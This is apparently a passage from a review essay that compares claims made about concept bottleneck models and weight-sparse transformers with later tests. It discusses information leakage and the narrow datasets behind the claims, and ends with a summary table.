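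Across four datasets and two network sizes, the f-CBM had the lowest leakage by CTL in seven of eight comparisons and by ICL in five, although the paper concludes that its leakage was consistently the lowest. On birds with the larger network, its CTL was 0.045, against 0.025 for an independently trained CBM, and its concept error was more than three times as high. Its task accuracy was 85.3%, 13 points above the independent CBM but more than 10 points below a standard network.

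The data were also easier than the dataset names suggest. The designers used 15 of the 200 bird species and 4 of the 24 categories in a news dataset. They created the text about each bird from its attribute labels, so the input partly stated the concepts the model had to predict. The designers themselves also adapted the three rival methods to images and text.

Some of the evidence does go beyond the measure used in training. On the news data, adding the penalty cut CTL from 0.279 to 0.075 and also lowered ICL, which training had not targeted. More importantly, the f-CBM's accuracy kept improving as the designers corrected its concepts, as a less leaky model's should. None of the other three models kept improving, and one got worse. But the designers ran this test on only one dataset, where the f-CBM was already right 97.7% of the time and so could gain at most 2.3 points. The new label predictor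 might also account for part of the improvement.

### What designers can say in reply

A first paper has to show that an idea can work, and a small task with clean data is a sensible place to start. Even *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses, from the statistical tests it recommends. This justifies running a narrow test, but not basing a broad claim on it. Gao and colleagues describe their circuits as having "an unprecedented level of human understandability", which readers could easily take to cover more than three selected circuits.

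Designers sometimes report the limits of their own work. Elhage and colleagues reported that SoLU hid some features, and later said they no longer had confidence in their measure. Gao and colleagues state how they chose their examples and acknowledge that scaling is unsolved, and the f-CBM paper includes its unfavourable results in a table. Careful readers can then correct for the overstatement, but people who read only the abstract or conclusion often cannot.

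Critics also choose their cases, and a test chosen to break a design can understate its gain. Mahinpei and colleagues asked a model about 4s and 5s in data that contained neither digit, and Drori's nonsense task has no counterpart in ordinary text. Such cases show that a failure is possible, but not how common it is. PartImageNet also puts hard CBMs at a disadvantage because its concept list is incomplete. The autoregressive model did nearly as well there as that list allows, so a designer could fairly object to blaming the model for its low accuracy.

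The table sets the main claims beside the later tests.

| Claim | Original test | Later test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBMs are about as accurate as standard networks (Koh and colleagues) | Knee x-rays and birds | Three image datasets (Alshami and colleagues) | Within 3 points on birds, 6 and 9 points behind on the others |
| Correcting concepts improves answers (Koh and colleagues) | Simulated expert | 705 people (Bogani and colleagues) | People benefited when the task was hard and the concepts were easy to check |
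| Hard CBMs avoid leakage at little cost (Havasi and colleagues) | Hospital records and birds, complete concepts | Three image datasets (Alshami and colleagues) | Almost no leakage, but a large loss of accuracy when concepts were missing |
| The minimal CBM restricts leakage (Almudévar and colleagues) | Artificial images and photographs | PartImageNet (Alshami and colleagues) | 72% accuracy where the true concepts support 12%, so much information still leaks |
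| SoLU makes more neurons interpretable (Elhage and colleagues) | Blinded ratings of strong activations | The designers' own further experiments | More neurons look readable, but the designers no longer trust this as a sign of monosemanticity |
| Weight-sparse transformers have smaller circuits (Gao and colleagues) | 20 Python tasks | Three language tasks (Drori) | Held clearly on two tasks, but circuits can misrepresent the model |
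| Parts of weight-sparse transformers are readable (Gao and colleagues) | Three selected circuits | Randomly sampled weights (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim) | 15% passed, far more than in dense models |
| Unsupervised CBMs learn concepts with one meaning (their designers) | The designers' own measures and user studies | Two automated measures and 45 people (Alshami and colleagues) | The measures disagree, and some of the testers had designed the models |
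| The f-CBM leaks least (*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*) | Scores closely tied to its training penalty | Corrections on one news dataset, by the same designers | Supported there, but not the lowest leakage on birds with the larger network |
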